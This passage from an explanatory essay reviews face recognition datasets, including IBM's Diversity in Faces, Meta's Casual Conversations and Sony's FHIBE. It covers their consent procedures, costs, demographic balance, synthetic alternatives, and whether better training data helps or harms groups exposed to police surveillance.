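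The 2,466 new pictures must therefore show roughly 2,250 people, and adding them raises the share of people aged 20 or under from less than 4 per cent to about 30 per cent. LFW+ was meant for software that estimates age, sex and race, which needs only one picture of each person. It would be much less useful for testing recognition, because few of the added children have the two pictures needed for a same-person pair. Raji and Fried object that such datasets put children at risk by exposing their biometric information.

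IBM tried to improve diversity on a much larger scale. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity in Faces*, argued that age, sex and skin colour are too crude to describe how faces differ. They released annotations of nearly a million faces, using ten sets of measurements and labels, including facial distances, areas and ratios, symmetry, contrast and skin colour. The dataset does not record which pictures show the same person, so researchers cannot use it alone to train a network to tell people apart. It was meant to help them work out what a balanced dataset would look like.

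The pictures came from the Flickr release that MegaFace also used, which covers uploads from 2004 to 2014, according to *YFCC100M* (2015). Merler and colleagues chose it partly for its Creative Commons licences, because they had to respect copyright and privacy rules, but IBM had not asked the people in the pictures for permission. The researchers also acknowledged that Flickr's users are not a representative group.

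NBC News reported this in March 2019. IBM said people could have their pictures removed, but they had to send links to the pictures, and IBM had not published a list of those it had used. Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued the company in 2020 under the state's biometric privacy law. The dataset was clearly open to a suit because it included facial measurements and the law covers scans of face geometry. A federal judge let the main claims go ahead that September, without deciding whether IBM had broken the law.

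The same two men also sued companies that had obtained the dataset, including Amazon and Microsoft. In October 2022 a federal judge in Washington State ruled for both companies without a trial, because their staff had downloaded the data outside Illinois and the Illinois law did not apply to conduct outside the state. The judge did not decide whether a company needs consent to measure faces in public photographs.

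### Datasets of paid volunteers

Research on bias has itself depended on pictures collected without permission. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the data used in 558 fairness papers. Nine datasets appeared in ten or more papers, and the only face dataset among them was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs from the web. Racial Faces in the Wild came from MS-Celeb-1M. MORPH, another common test set, consists of mugshots.

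In 2021 Meta, then called Facebook, offered an alternative called Casual Conversations, a collection of one-minute videos of paid actors talking about everyday subjects (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, 2021). The actors gave their own age and gender, so nobody had to guess these from their appearance. Eight raters judged each person's skin type, and a vote counted half if the rater was unsure. Meta had made the recordings for a competition to detect deepfakes, and all five winning detectors struggled with fake videos of people with darker skin.

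All the actors in the first Casual Conversations dataset were in the United States. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor recorded in seven countries. Participants could skip any question about themselves and could withdraw their data at any time. Most were under 40, and none of the videos come from Africa or Europe.

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) covers far more countries. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, explain that participants could send old or new photographs of themselves, so the pictures date from 2011 to 2024. Recruitment messages had to warn people that their pictures would be public and that someone might misuse them, for example to make deepfakes.

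| | Casual Conversations (2021) | Casual Conversations v2 (2023) | FHIBE (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,011 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Recordings | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos | 10,318 photographs |
| Places | Five US cities | Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the US and Vietnam | 81 countries and areas |
| Pay | Yes, amount not published | Yes, amount not published | At least the local minimum wage; median 12 times that |
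| Withdrawal | By email | At any time | At any time, keeping the pay |
| Training | Not with the labels supplied | Yes, but not with certain labels | No, except to detect or reduce bias |

Meta's datasets are harder to judge against the definition of informed consent. According to Popular Science's *Meta attempts a new, more 'inclusive' AI training dataset*, outside firms recruited the participants for the second version and set their pay by local market value. Meta declined to say how much they were paid. Xiang and colleagues note that the paper on the second version does not explain how Meta obtained consent. We know that people agreed and received money, but not what they read before agreeing or whether the pay was fair.

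Sony has published much more about its procedure. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, explain how a withdrawal works:

1. The person asks Sony to delete some or all of their data, and Sony checks who they are.
2. Sony releases a new version of the dataset without those pictures, with replacements where possible.
3. It emails everyone who downloaded the old version and tells them to delete it, as the terms of use require.

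Sony can do this because users must register with a name, an organisation and a purpose. It promises to deal with each request within 30 days, and will not keep anyone's data for more than 20 years. Like Microsoft, it cannot erase copies on other people's computers. A withdrawal also has no effect on existing software or publications, which participants knew when they signed.

### What permission cost

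Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept 10,318 of them, or roughly $30 per published image. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $30 an image, a dataset the size of CASIA-WebFace would cost about $15 million and one the size of VGGFace2 about $99 million. A training set could be cheaper per image, since it would not need FHIBE's detailed outlines of hair, clothing and limbs. Even so, the price helps explain why companies and universities preferred search engines.

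Sony excluded 5,855 images, a fifth of everything it had bought, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It later removed another 3,848 because the person who submitted them might not have been the person in them. Its staff then searched the web for 400 people chosen at random from the 2,017 who remained, found pictures of 14, and removed those people too. At the same rate, about 57 of the people they did not check would also have pictures online. Some of these people may have posted the pictures themselves, so the figure does not measure fraud, but it shows that a signed form does not prove consent.

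Fair pay may have encouraged the cheating. Recruitment firms offered more for groups that were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to send a stranger's photograph. The minimum-wage rule may also have tempted people to pretend they lived in richer countries. Xiang and colleagues can only guess at the motives, but the images they removed were more likely to show people who were older, had lighter skin, or had European, American or Oceanian ancestry.

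Sony asked for permission to use the faces in FHIBE and still drew about 45 per cent of its images from Africa and 41 per cent from Asia and Oceania, compared with 4 per cent from Europe. Older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented, whereas face datasets usually have too few people with darker skin. Participants had to pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China, California, Illinois, Texas and Washington State could not take part. The datasheet gives no reason for excluding the four states, but all have privacy or biometric laws that could expose Sony to claims. Laws meant to secure people's consent may therefore have prevented some of them from taking part.

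Volunteers' pictures are also less varied than pictures from the web. Xiang and colleagues compared datasets using the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different images a collection contains. FHIBE scored 70, compared with 42 for the second Casual Conversations dataset and 29 for the first. Three scraped collections scored between 86 and 151. People in FHIBE tend to stand near the camera and in the middle of the picture, which probably helps explain why software often did better on it than on scraped test sets. A good score on FHIBE could therefore overstate how well a system works in the street.

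### Enough for a test, too few for training

The three datasets together have 10,559 people if nobody appears twice, almost exactly as many as CASIA-WebFace. VGGFace2 has 9,131 and WebFace42M more than 2 million. Together, the datasets collected with permission are therefore comparable in number of people to the public training sets of 2014, but they have far fewer pictures of each person than VGGFace2.

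Laboratories could not freely combine the three datasets for training anyway. FHIBE's terms forbid training except for work on detecting or reducing bias. The rules for the first Casual Conversations are less clear. Hazirbas and colleagues say that they limit it to evaluation, but Meta's *Casual Conversations Dataset* (2021), a summary for users, allows training without the supplied labels. Training a recognition network requires information about which videos show the same person, so the dataset's usefulness for this purpose depends largely on whether the participants' code numbers count as labels. For the second version, Porgali and colleagues rule out training on age, gender, disability and physical attributes, but do not mention the code numbers. Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) refers users to the licence for the full terms. If the licence allows such training, the second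 version is the most promising of the three, though five short videos of each person would give a network little variety.

A few thousand people can provide millions of comparisons for testing. One picture of each of FHIBE's 1,981 people makes nearly 2 million different-person pairs, and the second Casual Conversations dataset could supply over 15 million. That is enough to measure a low false match rate overall, but not for every small group. Xiang and colleagues divide FHIBE into 1,234 groups by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. The median group has nine images, which make only 36 pairs even if each shows a different person. Testers also have to watch for people with two ID numbers, because Sony numbered those who submitted pictures separately from those who appeared beside them. Hutiri and Hoag advise leaving pictures of two people out of verification tests.

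FHIBE's detailed labels can still help researchers find out why networks are less accurate for some groups. Three recognition networks were less accurate for people who use "she", and Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. They suggest making networks less sensitive to changes in hair instead of collecting more women's faces. This may not be enough, because Albiero's group had found an accuracy gap between the sexes even after controlling for hair over the forehead.

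### Artificial faces

A third approach is to train on computer-generated faces. For DigiFace-1M, released in 2022, Microsoft researchers used computer graphics to make 1.22 million pictures of 110,000 invented people. They started from a three-dimensional model of the head, based on scans of 511 people who had consented, and varied the face, hair, skin, pose and lighting. The labels are correct because the designers specify the identity in each picture, and they can also choose the demographic composition.

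Most later datasets come from neural networks that learn to generate faces from photographs. The table compares three artificial datasets with CASIA-WebFace by average accuracy on the five standard pair tests. The recognition networks were not identical, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Training set | People | Images | Average accuracy | Source of the faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
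| DigiFace-1M, 2022 | 110,000 | 1.22 million | 86.4% | Graphics, from scans with consent |
| DCFace, 2023 | 60,000 | 1.2 million | 91.2% | Generator trained on CASIA-WebFace and Flickr faces |
| HSFace300K, 2024 | 300,000 | 15 million | 93.5% | Generator trained on part of WebFace42M |
| CASIA-WebFace, 2014 | 10,575 | 494,414 | 94.7% | Photographs from IMDb |

The 2025 datasets VFace100K and VFace300K finally beat CASIA-WebFace on average, but they needed 4 million and 12 million images, about 8 and 24 times as many as CASIA-WebFace has. The accuracy gap has therefore nearly closed at this modest level, but mostly through generators trained on scraped faces. Among the artificial datasets in the table, the one with the best claim to consent gives the lowest accuracy.

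A generator may also reproduce the faces it learned from. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024), Hatef Otroshi Shahreza and Sébastien Marcel searched six datasets of synthetic faces for close matches to the generators' training photographs and found some in all six. Someone who never agreed to be in CASIA-WebFace could therefore appear in a dataset advertised as free of real people.

Artificial faces have not solved the problem of unequal accuracy either. The VFace paper reports that networks trained on artificial faces were more biased than those trained on real ones. VFace datasets can contain any number of artificial people, but a generator trained on few faces from a group may not produce convincing variety within that group.

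### Whether inclusion helps the people included

Even a dataset made entirely with consent could harm the groups it is expanded to include. Raji and Fried stress that governments supported face recognition from the start to identify suspects, and call it a "military and carceral technology". If the police already watch a group more closely, software that recognises its members better makes them easier to track. Xiang and colleagues raise a related worry about "hypervisibility" when developers seek out more pictures of marginalised people.

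The usual reply is that people left out of the training data can still be included in a search. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software matched a shop's security video to his driving-licence photograph. He was among the people the software could match because he had a licence. NIST found high false match rates for African and East Asian faces, so people in those groups run a greater risk of the same mistake.

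Some popular evidence for this reply is weaker. Raji and Fried cite a test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which Amazon's software matched 27 athletes, mostly from minorities, to mugshots. Without knowing how many of the athletes tested were from minorities, we cannot tell whether the software matched them at a higher rate. Raji and Fried also cite police trials in London in which 96 per cent of identifications were wrong. That figure is the share of alerts that were false, which can be high even when the false match rate is low, because hardly anyone who walks past a camera is on the watchlist.

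An invented example shows what both sides have in mind. Cameras scan 100,010 people from one group, ten of whom are on a watchlist.

| | False alerts | People on the list found | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before better training data | 100 | 7 | 93% |
| After better training data | 10 | 9 | 53% |

Ninety fewer innocent people get a false alert, which is a large benefit to the group. Finding two more people on the list may also be a benefit, depending on whether they are wanted for something such as murder or for something such as organising a protest. But if the better results persuade the police to scan ten times as many people, the number of false alerts returns to 100.

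The reply is therefore convincing where the police will use the software anyway and keep its use within limits, but much weaker where poor accuracy is the main thing stopping them from using it. IBM took the objection seriously enough to stop selling general-purpose face recognition in June 2020, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling.

Sony tries to avoid the problem with terms that forbid using FHIBE to evaluate law enforcement tools. The ban keeps the volunteers' pictures from helping to improve police systems, but it also prevents critics from using them to show that such a system is unfair.
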